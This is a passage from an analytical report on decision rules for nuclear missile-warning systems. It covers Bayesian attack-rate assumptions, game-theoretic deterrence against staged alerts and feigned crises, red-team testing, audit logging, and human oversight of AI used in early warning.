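A designer can exclude such absurd rates by setting a highest plausible attack rate. The minimax rule is then the best rule for that rate. The defender acts on every weak alarm if the rate is 1% and on none if it is 0.1%. The designer is therefore choosing a constant rate again, and the choice depends on what the opponent could gain from attacking.

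### A floor and a ceiling

The defender can set a floor below which the assumed attack rate can't fall. With a floor of 0.3%, a weak alarm gives a posterior of at least 54%, just above the threshold for responding, so an adversary can't get the defender to ignore it by staging alerts or waiting for a calm period. The defender responds to 99% of attacks at all times, but also makes about 36 false responses a year instead of one in about 27 years. A floor of 0.2% would prevent nearly all of those false responses, but a weak alarm could then give a posterior of only 44%, so the adversary could still get the defender to ignore it.

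The floor causes far fewer false responses if it applies only while the opponent's forces are on alert. The rule that cuts the rate after each quiet alert would stop cutting at 0.3%, and thirteen staged alerts of one window each would produce a false response only 1.3% of the time. Even if alerts took up 30 days a year, the defender should expect only three false responses. This floor protects against staged alerts but not against an attack from a period of calm. The designer has to decide whether protection against an attack from calm is worth the 33 additional false responses that come with applying the floor at all times.

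A ceiling limits how far a feigned crisis can raise the assumed rate. A ceiling of 0.2% keeps a weak alarm below the threshold however threatening the opponent looks, but it also does so when the crisis is genuine. Because the ceiling applies only to the assumed rate, the posterior can still rise as signals accumulate. Starting from 0.2%, two weak alarms in a row raise the posterior to 99.7% if the defender treats them as independent, even though a single fault can produce both.

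A time limit on the crisis setting is a milder alternative. If the setting lapses after three days unless a different kind of evidence arrives, a feigned crisis has a 26% chance of producing a false weak alarm, compared with 63% over ten days. An opponent who intends to attack can wait for the setting to lapse, so a time limit works best with a minimum response in calm periods.

### Signs that are expensive to fake

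The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished *signals*, which a government can easily send to convey its intentions, from *indices*, which indicate how it will behave and are too demanding or too much a part of it to fake. A promise of peace is a signal, while moving fuel and ammunition to the front is closer to an index. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, Jervis drew this distinction in a 1970 book, and scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals.

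The distinction suggests ignoring hostile statements, one of the three invented crisis indicators from the previous section, because the opponent can fake or avoid them at a penalty of 0.01.

| What triggers the crisis setting | Value of a surprise attack | Cost of feigning a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Statements, submarines or troops | −0.21 | 0.01 |
| Submarines or troops | −0.20 | 0.05 |
| Troops only | +0.10 | 0.20 |

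If the defender ignores the statements, feigning a crisis costs five times as much, and a surprise attack remains almost as unattractive as before. If the defender also ignores the submarines, feigning a crisis costs four times as much again, but a surprise attack becomes worthwhile. No choice among these three indicators protects fully against both.

The two columns depend on different losses. A sign should raise the assumed rate only if the opponent would lose a lot by faking it, and its absence should lower the rate only if an attacker would lose a lot by doing without it. In this example, submarines that stay in port are fairly reassuring because the opponent would lose 0.30 by leaving them there before an attack, but polite speeches are not reassuring at all.

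As with staged alerts, only the extra cost of faking a sign counts. Expensive signs can also be common for innocent reasons, so the designer still needs to estimate how often each one appears without an attack. An opponent that learns which index the defender relies on can also focus its spending on manipulating that index.

Jervis's work on perception suggests that analysts should also write down the weights before a crisis. According to Snyder, the main message of that work is that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see. Analysts who choose the weights during a crisis may therefore decide that the signs that fit their theory are the ones that are hardest to fake.

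Weighting helps least against missiles that are always ready to launch.

### Random responses and commitment

One way to add randomness is to vary unpredictably how much each quiet alert lowers the rate. This does little good if the rate still falls on average, because an opponent who can easily stage alerts will stage more of them. A more useful method is to respond to a share of weak alarms, chosen at random, and to keep that share the same in calm periods and after any number of quiet alerts.

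In the earlier analysis of the police game, a share of 38.5% left the example attacker indifferent about attacking. At 39%, the defender answers 75.2% of attacks, and the value of an attack to the attacker is slightly negative. The attacker therefore does not attack, and the defender makes about 14 false responses a year.

*Commitment* helps here, meaning that the defender fixes the rule in advance and the opponent takes it as given. Without it, the defender also acts on 38.5% of weak alarms, but the attacker still attacks in 0.26% of windows, the equilibrium rate. If a needless response and an unanswered attack each count as a loss of 1, the defender loses about 37 a year without commitment and about 14 with it.

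Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this inspector leadership in *Inspection games*. The inspector becomes the leader by announcing a strategy and keeping to it. Police in Los Angeles have taken a similar approach to airport security, using randomised schedules on the assumption that an attacker will watch the patrols before choosing a target.

#### Why the rule has to be visible and believed

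A defender who has committed to a rule is soon tempted to break it. If the rule works, nobody attacks, so every weak alarm is false. The person who has to order the fourteenth dispersal of the year can truthfully say that the previous thirteen were unnecessary. The defender would save money by quietly ignoring the next alarm, but an opponent who expects this is no longer deterred.

A crew that compares each posterior with the 50% threshold can't follow this rule either, since it would ignore every weak alarm in calm periods. The share has to apply even when an attack looks unlikely. A machine could draw the random numbers and keep to the share consistently, which helps the defender here, although the same consistency would help an opponent exploit a weaker rule.

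Outsiders would find the policy difficult to verify because they can see bombers disperse but can't see the alarms that the defender ignored. Suppose an opponent knows how often the detector gives weak alarms and wants to tell whether the defender disperses the bombers after 38.5% of them, which deters the opponent, or after 30%, which doesn't. The first share produces about 14 dispersals a year and the second about 11. These numbers vary enough by chance that the opponent would need about five years of observation to be reasonably sure which share the defender uses. The defender would have to supplement the record of dispersals with published orders, invited observers or equipment that disperses the bombers automatically.

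Responding at random is also hard to defend politically. If missiles destroyed the bombers after the crew ignored a weak alarm because of a random draw, no inquiry would be satisfied with the explanation that the policy was optimal. A designer can partly avoid this problem by ranking weak alarms on some further detail, such as brightness, and acting on the top 39%. If real launches tend to be brighter, the system also responds to more attacks for the same number of false responses. But an opponent who knows the ranking may be able to make its missiles look dimmer.

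#### How much commitment depends on the attacker's payoffs

The right share depends on how much the attacker gains. The table keeps its loss from an answered attack at 1.

| Gain from an unanswered attack | Attacks the defender must answer | Share of weak alarms | False responses a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 60% | None | About 1 in 27 years |
| 2 | 67% | 17% | 6 |
| 3 | 75% | 38.5% | 14 |
| 4 | 80% | 51% | 19 |
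| 9 | 90% | 77% | 28 |

Deterrence fails abruptly if the defender underestimates the attacker's gain. If the defender commits to responding to 39% of weak alarms because it believes the gain is 3, but the gain is actually 4, the attacker has a positive expected gain on every occasion. Raising the share to 55% or 60% would provide a margin for error but add six to eight false responses a year. With a large enough margin, the rule becomes the 0.3% floor, under which the defender responds to every weak alarm and deters any attacker whose gain is less than 99.

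### What secrecy can and can't do

Commitment requires the opponent to know the rule, so it conflicts with the wish to keep warning procedures secret. Secrecy has one advantage, which is that an opponent that doesn't know the rule may be deterred by uncertainty, without the defender making any false responses.

Suppose the defender secretly acts only on strong alarms, but the opponent thinks there is a 40% chance that it also acts on every weak alarm. The opponent then expects the defender to answer about 76% of attacks, so attacking isn't worthwhile. The bluff doesn't last long if dispersals are easy to see. A defender who acted on every weak alarm would make about three false responses a month. After seeing none for a month, the opponent would lower its 40% estimate to about 3% and be willing to attack. Secrecy lasts longer for steps that leave no outward sign, such as waking senior officers.

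A secret rule can also leak without the defender knowing, and the defender then keeps relying on a rule that the opponent has learned to exploit. Secrecy does little to protect the rule driven by crisis indicators, because an opponent can easily guess it.

A defender can make part of its behaviour public and keep the rest secret. *Computing equilibria with partial commitment* analyses games in which an attacker can observe only some aspects of the defender's behaviour. The paper treats commitment as the usual assumption when an attacker can watch repeatedly, and a Nash equilibrium as arguably more natural when it can't. For a warning system, this suggests publicising the minimum share of weak alarms that leads to a protective response, since that deters attack. The defender can keep secret the sensors' weaknesses and where the bombers go, since an opponent could only use that knowledge to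 do harm.

### Detectors for fraud and computer intrusion

Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2004), in *Configuration of Detection Software*, compare two ways for a firm to set the sensitivity of its fraud-detection software. A more sensitive setting catches more fraud but raises more false alarms. Under what they call decision theory, the firm assumes that fraudsters attack at a fixed rate, whatever setting it chooses. Under game theory, it takes their reaction into account.

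They found that the firm using game theory usually has lower costs, because the firm that assumes a fixed attack rate often makes its software too sensitive or not sensitive enough. But if the two sides move simultaneously and the two methods recommend sufficiently similar settings, the firm that assumes a fixed rate does as well or better.

The two methods also need different information. The game-theoretic firm has to know what users gain and lose from fraud, which is difficult to estimate, while the other firm needs only the probability of fraud, which is easier to obtain. In an earlier conference paper, *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003) accept that the fixed-rate method suits many kinds of classification software and object to it only where hackers adjust to the setting.

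#### When a detector makes things worse

A detector can have negative value. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, show that an intrusion detector benefits a firm only if its detection rate exceeds a threshold, which depends on what hackers gain and lose. A detector above the threshold helps the firm more by deterring hackers than by detecting them, while one below it encourages them.

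The reason is easiest to see in the model's forerunner, Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*. A firm can investigate any user, whether or not the detector has flagged that user. Suppose, with invented figures, that an investigation costs 5% of the damage from a hack, always finds a hack if there is one, and recovers half the damage. The firm then investigates only users who seem at least 10% likely to be hackers. Suppose also that every user would hack if it paid, that hackers hold back only if the firm investigates at least 75% of them, and that the detector flags 10% of honest users. The model then gives these results:

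| Detector | Users who hack | Average loss per user, as a share of the damage from one hack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Flags 80% of hackers | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Flags 70% of hackers | 25% | 17.5% |

If the detector flags 80% of hackers, the firm can deter them by investigating most of the flagged users and nobody else. If it flags only 70%, the firm also has to investigate some unflagged users. Unflagged users are less likely to be hackers, so the firm will investigate them only if hacking is common enough to make this worthwhile, and hacking therefore rises to that level.

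The example detector has the same problem if its owner discards weak alarms, because strong alarms accompany only 60% of attacks and deterrence requires 75%. In the 2005 model, a detector never hurts a firm that chooses the best setting for the hackers it faces. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu found that a firewall and a detector that each help on their own can do harm together. Choosing settings for satellites and radars separately could be a similar mistake.

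#### Whether this requires game theory

van Binsbergen and Marx (2007), in *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, replied that the 2004 comparison was unfair to decision analysis. An analyst can draw a decision tree for the side that moves first and, after each of its choices, enter the probability that the other side will respond in a given way. If those probabilities come from the other side's best response, the tree gives the same answer as game theory.

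In the warning example, one branch might be to act on 30% of weak alarms and another to act on 40%. An analyst who assumes the same attack rate on both will recommend the branch with the better average result at that rate. A careful analyst works out that the attacker will attack on the first branch and hold back on the second, and so chooses the second. Van Binsbergen and Marx prove the equivalence for games in which the second mover has a single best response to each of the first mover's choices and the equilibrium is in pure strategies.

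They accept that simultaneous games are harder. When the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, as in the police game, an analyst can't find it in a single pass through the tree. The analyst has to draw one tree for each side and revise both until each side's expectations match what the other would do, which may never happen. In a footnote, they show how commitment removes the difficulty. A firm can stop all shirking by committing to inspect its workers slightly more often than the indifference point.

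Van Binsbergen and Marx also correct the proof in Cavusoglu and Raghunathan's 2004 paper, which looked for the firm's best strategy among those that make honesty strictly better for the user. No best one exists, because for any such strategy, another that makes honesty better by a smaller margin also deters fraud and costs the firm less. In equilibrium, the user is exactly indifferent between honesty and fraud but commits no fraud.

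The correction hardly changes the recommended setting, but it matters to a designer because a real rule needs a margin. The theoretical optimum in the warning example is exactly 38.46% of weak alarms, and at that point the attacker has no reason to prefer restraint.

The reply is convincing about method, and the practical warning still holds. An analyst can use either a decision tree or a game model, as long as the attack rate in it changes with the rule.

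#### What carries over to nuclear warning

The central result also applies to any opponent that gains only from an unanswered attack. The rule affects how often such an opponent attacks, so the rule's value can't be judged from its error rates. Cavusoglu, Raghunathan and Yue (2008), in *Decision-Theoretic and Game-Theoretic Approaches to IT Security Investment*, extend this argument to security budgets, since hackers also react to what a firm buys. A defender choosing between better sensors and better-protected bombers faces a similar decision.

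The 2002 model's numbers don't apply to nuclear warning. A firm has many users, so an equilibrium rate of 1.4% can describe the share of them who hack. With a single nuclear opponent, the rate can only describe the defender's uncertainty about what that opponent will do. The model also makes two assumptions that don't fit a missile attack. It assumes that hackers gain a fixed amount from breaking in, partly because earlier research found that they usually want something other than money, and that the firm recovers part of the damage if it catches them.

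A bank can estimate the probability of fraud from past cases, but a nuclear warning system has no past attacks to count, so a fixed attack rate also loses its main practical advantage. The designer has to guess both the attack rate and the opponent's payoffs. Guessing the payoffs is more informative, because a designer with a rough idea of whether the opponent expects devastating retaliation whatever the rule can judge whether the rule can affect the opponent's decision at all.

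The largest difference is the harm a false alarm can do. Investigating an honest employee wastes some of the firm's time but doesn't turn the employee into a fraudster, whereas dispersing bombers needlessly may convince a peaceful government that it is about to be attacked. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on inspections, points out that inspector and inspected both want to avoid false alarms. Nuclear opponents share that interest more strongly, so even a hostile government has a reason to announce its test launches.

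### Separating protective responses from launch

A defender can limit the harm from a manipulated rate by using the rate only to decide on protective responses. Launching weapons would require evidence that is convincing even if the defender assumes the situation is calm.

With the example detector, suppose a launch requires a posterior of 99.9%. On the crisis setting, a single strong alarm gives 99.98%, so one false strong alarm would be enough. The chance of one in a ten-day crisis is about 0.1%. At the calm rate, a strong alarm gives only 86%, and the defender needs a second alarm of either kind to pass 99.9%. If the second alarm must come in the next window, the chance of a false launch signal in ten days falls to about one in a million. A feigned crisis could still wear out the bombers, but it could no longer lower the standard for launching. This improvement requires the two alarms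 to be independent, so they should come from different kinds of sensor.

Excluding the crisis rate from the launch decision is cruder than setting a separate threshold for each step, but people can understand and check it. A strict Bayesian will object that an attack has only one probability at a given moment, so only the thresholds should differ between steps. This is correct when the rate is an honest estimate. But to get the same protection from the threshold alone, the designer would have to declare a wrongful launch more than 6,000 times as harmful as a timely launch is useful. Few governments would state such a figure or keep to it in a crisis.

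The rule also can't control what a leader believes. Ten days of confrontation will affect a president's decision, whatever rate the computers use. The separation can at least stop the warning staff from counting the crisis a second time by reporting an ordinary signal as high-confidence evidence.

#### Forces that can wait

The higher standard takes time to meet. Each window of the example detector lasts a little over 14 minutes, which could be all the time a president has after warning of an attack by land-based missiles. In practice, the rule may prevent the defender from ever launching before warheads land, which is tolerable only if enough of its forces would survive to retaliate.

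If they would, the case for separation becomes much stronger, because acting on warning is then less necessary for either purpose. Schelling made this point about forces that need not react quickly. In the example, if better protection cuts the attacker's gain from an unanswered attack to just under 1.5, down from 3, the defender can deter an attack by acting only on strong alarms. False responses then fall from 14 a year to one every 27 years. The defender also loses less by waiting, so its own action threshold rises.

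Measures that help forces survive an attack can cause accidents. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) recounts that in 1961 the United States began keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them on the ground. It stopped in 1968 after several accidents. In the last of them, a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, and the bombs' conventional explosives detonated, scattering plutonium over a large area. By then, American radars could give at least 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. A defender who relies on that warning accepts false alarms in exchange for fewer flying accidents. A defender with submarines at sea avoids much of this choice, but a state with a small arsenal may not have them.

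#### Protective steps that look like preparation for attack

The most serious objection to frequent protective responses is that an opponent may misread them. Jervis called the general problem the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. In Snyder's summary, Jervis thought the dilemma eases when defence is easier than attack, especially if observers can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Many protective steps are hard to classify this way. For example, submarines leaving port are harder to destroy and also better placed to fire.

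Opponents will notice when a state raises its readiness, and they can't safely assume the move is protective. Ford, in *Maximizing Decision Time for Nuclear Leaders*, describes American and Russian professionals watching each other at every moment for signs that the other is preparing an attack. Sagan and Suri, in *The Madman Nuclear Alert*, interpret the American alert of October 1969 as a threat.

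The less often a rule triggers a response, the more each response alarms the opponent. Suppose the opponent is sure that the defender would disperse its bombers before launching an attack. If false dispersals happen once in 27 years, seeing one on a given day multiplies the odds the opponent gives to an attack by about 10,000. If they happen 14 times a year, the factor is about 26. Frequent dispersals are less alarming individually, but each one is another opportunity for a misunderstanding. They would also hide the start of a real attack, much as Egypt's exercises did, and a suspicious opponent will realise this.

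The defender can reduce the danger by choosing steps that protect forces without making them more useful for an attack. It can move bombers to inland airfields without loading weapons, or shelter crews and check communications. It can also tell the opponent what a dispersal will look like and how it will end, preferably before any crisis, because during one the same explanation could be a deception.

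### A rule that combines the options

For an opponent that gains only from an unanswered attack, the most promising rule combines several of these options. The defender publicly commits to an inexpensive protective response to at least half of weak alarms, in both calm and crisis, and does not lower that share after a series of alerts that end without an attack. It responds to every weak alarm when submarines or troops move, and ignores hostile statements. The defender does not use the rate that governs these steps when deciding whether to launch.

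With the example detector, a defender using this rule responds to about 80% of attacks made in calm periods, so such an attack is worth −0.18 to the attacker. Staging alerts doesn't raise that value. A ten-day feigned crisis raises the chance of at least one false response from 39% to 63%, whereas under the original rule it raised the chance from 0.1% to 63%. The full response in a crisis is needed to deter the opponent described earlier who fears being attacked first, because deterring that opponent requires responding to 87.5% of attacks.

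The rule produces about 18 false responses a year, and in calm periods it deters an attack only if the attacker's gain from an unanswered attack is less than about 3.9 times its loss from an answered one. Whether the rule is worth adopting depends mostly on the opponent. A state that expects devastating retaliation in any case has no wish to attack under either rule, so the false responses prevent nothing and give that state's warning crews cause for alarm. Against such an opponent, the defender should ignore weak alarms in calm periods and spend the money on keeping its forces safe even without warning.

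## Testing the rule and watching it in service

Past cases, the usual check on a new rule, can't settle whether a rule for nuclear attack warning works, so the designer has to rely on adversarial tests before the rule enters service and careful records afterwards.

### Why past data can't validate a rule

No warning crew has ever detected a nuclear missile attack, because no country has launched one. That record limits the attack rate only loosely. Even a constant rate of 4.5% a year would have had a 1 in 20 chance of producing no attacks in 65 years. That rate is about 1 in 800,000 per window of the example detector, and a strong alarm would then give a posterior of 43%. At a rate of one attack in a thousand years, which the record also doesn't rule out, the same alarm would give a posterior of 1.6%.

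The sensors are easier to check than the assumed attack rate. Engineers can measure how often a satellite detects foreign test launches and how often it gives false alarms in quiet years, which gives a rough likelihood ratio. Nobody can measure the attack rate this way.

Alerts are more common than attacks, but the opponent decided when many alerts occurred and whether an attack followed. It made those decisions while the defender was using an older rule.

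The defender's response may also have made the opponent call off an attack that the log records as a false alarm, as may have happened when Israel mobilised in May 1973. Intelligence scholars call this a self-defeating warning, or a self-negating prophecy, because the warning leads to action that prevents the event it predicted. In *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise*, Handel (1977) used paradoxes of this kind to explain his pessimism about preventing surprise attacks. Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argues more generally that analysis and decision interact instead of following one another in order.

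A numerical example shows how this biases the estimated attack rate. Suppose there have been 1,000 alerts, and in ten of them the opponent meant to attack unless the defender responded. The defender responded to 90% of all alerts without knowing which were serious, so on average the opponent called off nine attacks and carried out one.

The logged attack rate is 0.1% per alert, but the opponent would have attacked in 1% of alerts if nobody had responded. The defender needs the second figure when deciding whether to respond. If each alert lasts one window of the example detector, a weak alarm gives a posterior of 28% at the logged rate and 80% at the 1% rate. A defender who trusts the log will therefore stop acting on weak alarms. The error grows with the share of alerts the defender responded to, and a defender who had responded to all of them would estimate a rate of zero.

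Counting only unanswered alerts reduces the bias. There were 100 of them and one ended in an attack, which gives the correct 1%. But if the crew had some idea which alerts were serious, and answered 95% of those, this method would give about half the true rate. With so few serious alerts, there was also a 35% chance that the defender would happen to answer all ten, leaving no attacks to count.

Recording every quiet alert as an attack averted would be equally wrong. *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, in The Cipher Brief, recounts that the director of the CIA flew to Moscow to deliver the American warning in person, and Russia still invaded Ukraine in February 2022. If responses in the example had stopped only half of the planned attacks they met, the logged rate would be 0.55% and the posterior after a weak alarm 68%. The size of the correction depends on how the opponent would have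 reacted, which the log can't show.

### A test plan

The most useful test uses a *red team*, a group that plays the opponent. The designer gives the team the written rule, the log and a budget in the same units as its gains and losses. The team then tries to exploit the rule with staged alerts, an attack in a calm period and a feigned crisis. The designer can calculate the opponent's best response beforehand and compare it with the result. The example attacker should find no plan worth more than zero against the combined rule from the previous section. If the red team finds one, the calculation left something out or the crew isn't following the rule.

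A second red team should play without knowing the rule. If it does nearly as well as the first, secrecy gave the defender little protection. Some sessions should contain no manipulation, and the crew shouldn't know which, because otherwise a crew that treated every threat as a trick would score well. The testers should also vary the red team's payoffs. In calm periods the combined rule fails when the gain from an unanswered attack exceeds about 3.9 times the loss from an answered one, and a team that always played with a gain of 3 times the loss would never discover this.

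#### A grid of assumed rates

The testers should then run the rule at a series of assumed attack rates from calm to crisis, with points on both sides of every rate at which the defender's action changes. This grid is for a rule that compares the posterior with a 50% threshold:

| Assumed attack rate per window | Posterior after a weak alarm | After a strong alarm | Defender acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
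| 1 in 36.5 million | 0.001% | 1.6% | Nothing |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.04% | 37.5% | Nothing |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.39% | 86% | Strong alarms |
| 1 in 500 | 44% | 99.9% | Strong alarms |
| 1 in 300 | 57% | 99.95% | Both |
| 1 in 100 | 80% | 99.98% | Both |

The first row corresponds to one attack in a thousand years. At that rate, the defender ignores even strong alarms and answers no attacks. A test that began at 1 in 100,000, the calm rate in the earlier examples, would miss this failure. The combined rule avoids it only if the crew responds to a fixed share of alarms regardless of the posterior probability of an attack.

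#### Average and worst-case performance

A test report should give both the average result and the worst result the red team achieved. The table compares the combined rule with the original rule, which acts on weak alarms only in a crisis. It uses the earlier assumptions that 90% of past attacks came in crises and that crises take up three days a year.

| Measure | Original rule | Combined rule |
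|---|---|---|
| Attacks answered, past mixture | 95% | 97% |
| Attacks answered, attacker chooses a calm period | 60% | 80% |
| False responses a year | 0.3 | 18 |
| False responses a year with 30 extra days of feigned crisis | 3.3 | 20 |

The worst cases differ by 20 percentage points, and that difference determines whether the example attacker gains or loses by attacking. A report that gave only the averages, which differ by two points, would make the benefit seem too small to justify the 18 false responses.

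#### Crews after many drills

Computer simulations of the written rule can't show whether crews will still follow it after years of needless responses. If crews skipped a quarter of the responses the combined rule requires after weak alarms in calm periods, they would act on 37.5% of those alarms instead of 50%, and an attack would again be worth slightly more than zero to the adversary. Drills can provide a basic check. If a crew skips a quarter of required responses, 11 drills have a 96% chance of exposing at least one skipped response.

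Measuring a crew's overall performance takes much longer. If the crew answers 80% of attacks, the testers need about 250 simulated attacks to estimate that share to within five percentage points. At one drill a week, this takes almost five years.

The testers should show the crew the same sensor evidence early in the series and again after dozens of drills, changing the surrounding details, and ask for a probability each time. They should also give some crews mostly accurate alarms and others mostly false ones, and compare how far each group's response falls, as the study of Ukrainian air-raid alerts did.

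One weakness of drills is that crews usually know they are drills. Inserting simulated attacks into an ordinary shift would be more realistic but dangerous. In November 1979, a training scenario on NORAD's computers appeared at American command posts as a real attack. Testers should therefore keep the simulation off the live system, even if this makes the test somewhat less realistic.

Handel recommends frequent exercises under conditions of surprise, and warns against relaxing when mobilisations become frequent. He also wants detailed criteria for telling real alarms from false ones, based on signs such as communications traffic, the behaviour of foreign advisers and simultaneous mobilisation in several hostile countries. Drills can show whether a crew still applies its criteria carefully on the fiftieth alert. His advice that it is always safer to mobilise when in doubt, even at very high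 cost, suits a vulnerable state that depends on reservists better than a nuclear power whose rival may mistake the mobilisation for preparation to attack.

A pass would mean the red team found no profitable way around the rule with the payoffs and budget it had, and the crews carried out the rule in drills. It would not show that the real opponent has those payoffs, that a real attack would look like the simulated ones, or that the assumed attack rates are correct. The designer learns more from a failure, because one profitable plan reveals a weakness whatever the true attack rate is.

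### What to log in service

A log should record the sensor evidence separately from the assumed attack rate. A posterior of 80% can come from a weak alarm at an assumed rate of 1 in 100, or from a strong alarm at 1 in 150,000. A reviewer who sees only the 80% can't tell which occurred. With both entries, the reviewer can recalculate the posterior at the calm rate of 1 in 100,000, which gives 0.39% for the weak alarm and 86% for the strong one. Only the response to the weak alarm depended on the raised rate and could therefore have resulted from a feigned crisis.

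Every change to the assumed attack rate needs its own entry, containing:

- the old rate, the new rate and the time of the change
- the event that caused it, and where the report of that event originally came from
- the person who made the change, or the program and its version
- the name of anyone who approved or overrode it

The program's version and each report's original source both matter, because retraining may change how the program treats the same event and five reports may all repeat one intercepted message.

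The warning log also needs more than two outcomes. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) challenges the practice of judging warnings simply as successes or failures. The log could distinguish an attack, no attack after the defender responded, no attack without a response, and an alert that nobody has yet explained. The absence of an attack is straightforward evidence that the opponent had not meant to attack on that occasion only if the defender did not respond.

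American intelligence agencies already have a related duty for their AI systems. Section 6602 of the annual defence policy act, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions*, requires the agencies' heads to track and evaluate the performance of the AI they buy or build. ARI, an advocacy group that helped shape parts of the act, says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that the section also covers the origin of data and continued testing. But the section isn't specific to missile warning, and a program can have excellent performance records that don't show what attack rate it assumed.

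Someone who doesn't set the rate should review the log regularly. The log also needs strong protection, because an opponent who could read it would know both the rule and the current rate.

### Signs of manipulation

A reviewer can test a rise in the assumed rate by removing each cause in turn. Suppose the odds of attack have risen about 1,000-fold, with hostile statements accounting for a factor of 200 and submarine movements for a factor of 5. Without the statements, the assumed rate would be about 1 in 20,000, and a weak alarm would give a posterior of 1.9% instead of 80%. Almost all of the rise therefore depends on the statements, which the opponent can easily fake.

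The reviewer also has to ask how cheaply someone could fake the *report* of an event. Mobilising troops is expensive, but a convincing video of a mobilisation order may not be. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света*, a Bulgarian news article, relays an argument by Erin Dumbacher in *Foreign Affairs* that a deepfake video could convince the leader of a nuclear-armed state that an opponent was about to strike first. Dumbacher also mentions the separate danger of an AI-supported intelligence platform raising a false alarm about a mobilisation. In 2023 a deepfake made people believe that President Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. In the earlier example with three crisis indicators, mobilised troops were the hardest to fake, at a cost of 0.20. If the rule accepts a video as proof of mobilisation, that cost might fall to the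 cost of a speech.

| Sign in the log | Manipulation it may indicate | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap indicators cause most of a rise | Feigned crisis | Genuine disputes also begin with hostile statements |
| The rate falls after a run of similar alerts | Staged alerts | The opponent has a yearly training cycle |
| Friendly statements lower the rate while forces stay ready | Attack timed for calm | Relations have improved, and forces change more slowly than speeches |
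| The opponent's alerts change soon after the defender's rule does | The opponent has learned the rule | Both governments are reacting to the same events |
| Test launches provoke extra alarms in quiet periods | An attempt to raise an automatically estimated rate | The opponent is developing a new missile |
| A program stops reacting to one kind of signal while total alarms hold steady | Corrupted training data | Engineers have repaired a sensor or updated the software |

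None of these signs is strong evidence alone. Suppose manipulation causes 5% of changes to the assumed rate, and a sign accompanies 60% of those changes and 20% of the others. Seeing the sign raises the probability of manipulation from 5% to about 14%. That justifies a second look by somebody with access to other intelligence, but not reversing the change. An opponent could also exploit a program that automatically discounted suspicious rises by making preparations for a real attack look like a clumsy bluff.

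### What is publicly known about AI in nuclear warning

Public sources from 2025 and 2026 describe far more plans for AI in missile warning than use. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes current American early-warning systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, while human operators interpret the information and assess the threat. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear operations are a lower priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, which focuses on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. It mentions some progress on using AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

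Agahi reports that in 2024 Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks by examining an object's speed, shape and altitude. The software would improve the likelihood ratio without changing the assumed attack rate. Agahi also describes proposals to compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, and to look for patterns in sensor readings that suggest a fault.

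The most detailed procurement document is the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), a request for proposals from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. Responses were due on 24 September 2026, so it describes a system the Pentagon wants rather than one in service. The software would cover space and missile threats in general, combining satellite images, radar, video and classified intelligence reports and displaying results within five seconds of receiving data. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) notes that the software's alerts could support human analysts or feed automated workflows.

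The request calls for each alert to carry a confidence score, but doesn't mention an assumed attack rate. The score could describe how well the sensor data match a missile, or it could be a posterior that already includes a judgement about the opponent's intentions. A crew that mistook a posterior for sensor evidence, and then made its own allowance for the crisis, would count the crisis twice. The Defense Innovation Unit asks for transparent reasoning and a record of where the data came from, which would help prevent this error if the record included the assumed rate. It also favours products that suppliers have validated on representative test cases, but nobody has a representative case of a nuclear attack to test them on.

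Two journalistic accounts go further. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* claims that AI is increasingly entering systems used to predict a nuclear launch, citing government documents, contracting records and commanders' statements. In *Nukes and AI*, Schneider introduces a discussion with former officials by saying that AI is starting to creep into nuclear command and early warning. The New Republic's claim is the most relevant to an adjustable attack rate, since predicting a launch requires some estimate of how likely one is. But it doesn't establish that a machine sets or changes that estimate.

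None of these sources shows a machine adjusting an assumed attack rate for nuclear warning. This is weak evidence that no such machine exists, because governments keep most details of their warning systems secret.

Official statements have concentrated on human control. In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted the resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. Its first operative paragraph, printed in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The committee vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report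 in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that every nuclear-weapon state opposed the resolution or abstained. The United States voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

A promise that humans will decide whether to use nuclear weapons doesn't prevent a machine from changing the attack probability they see. With the example detector, a president could be shown the same weak alarm as a 0.39% or an 80% chance of attack, depending on the assumed rate, and would still make the decision. The General Assembly's wording covers the systems as well as the decision, but it doesn't define what oversight requires. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. One such safeguard would be to show the leader the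 sensor evidence and the assumed rate separately, along with who or what last changed the rate.
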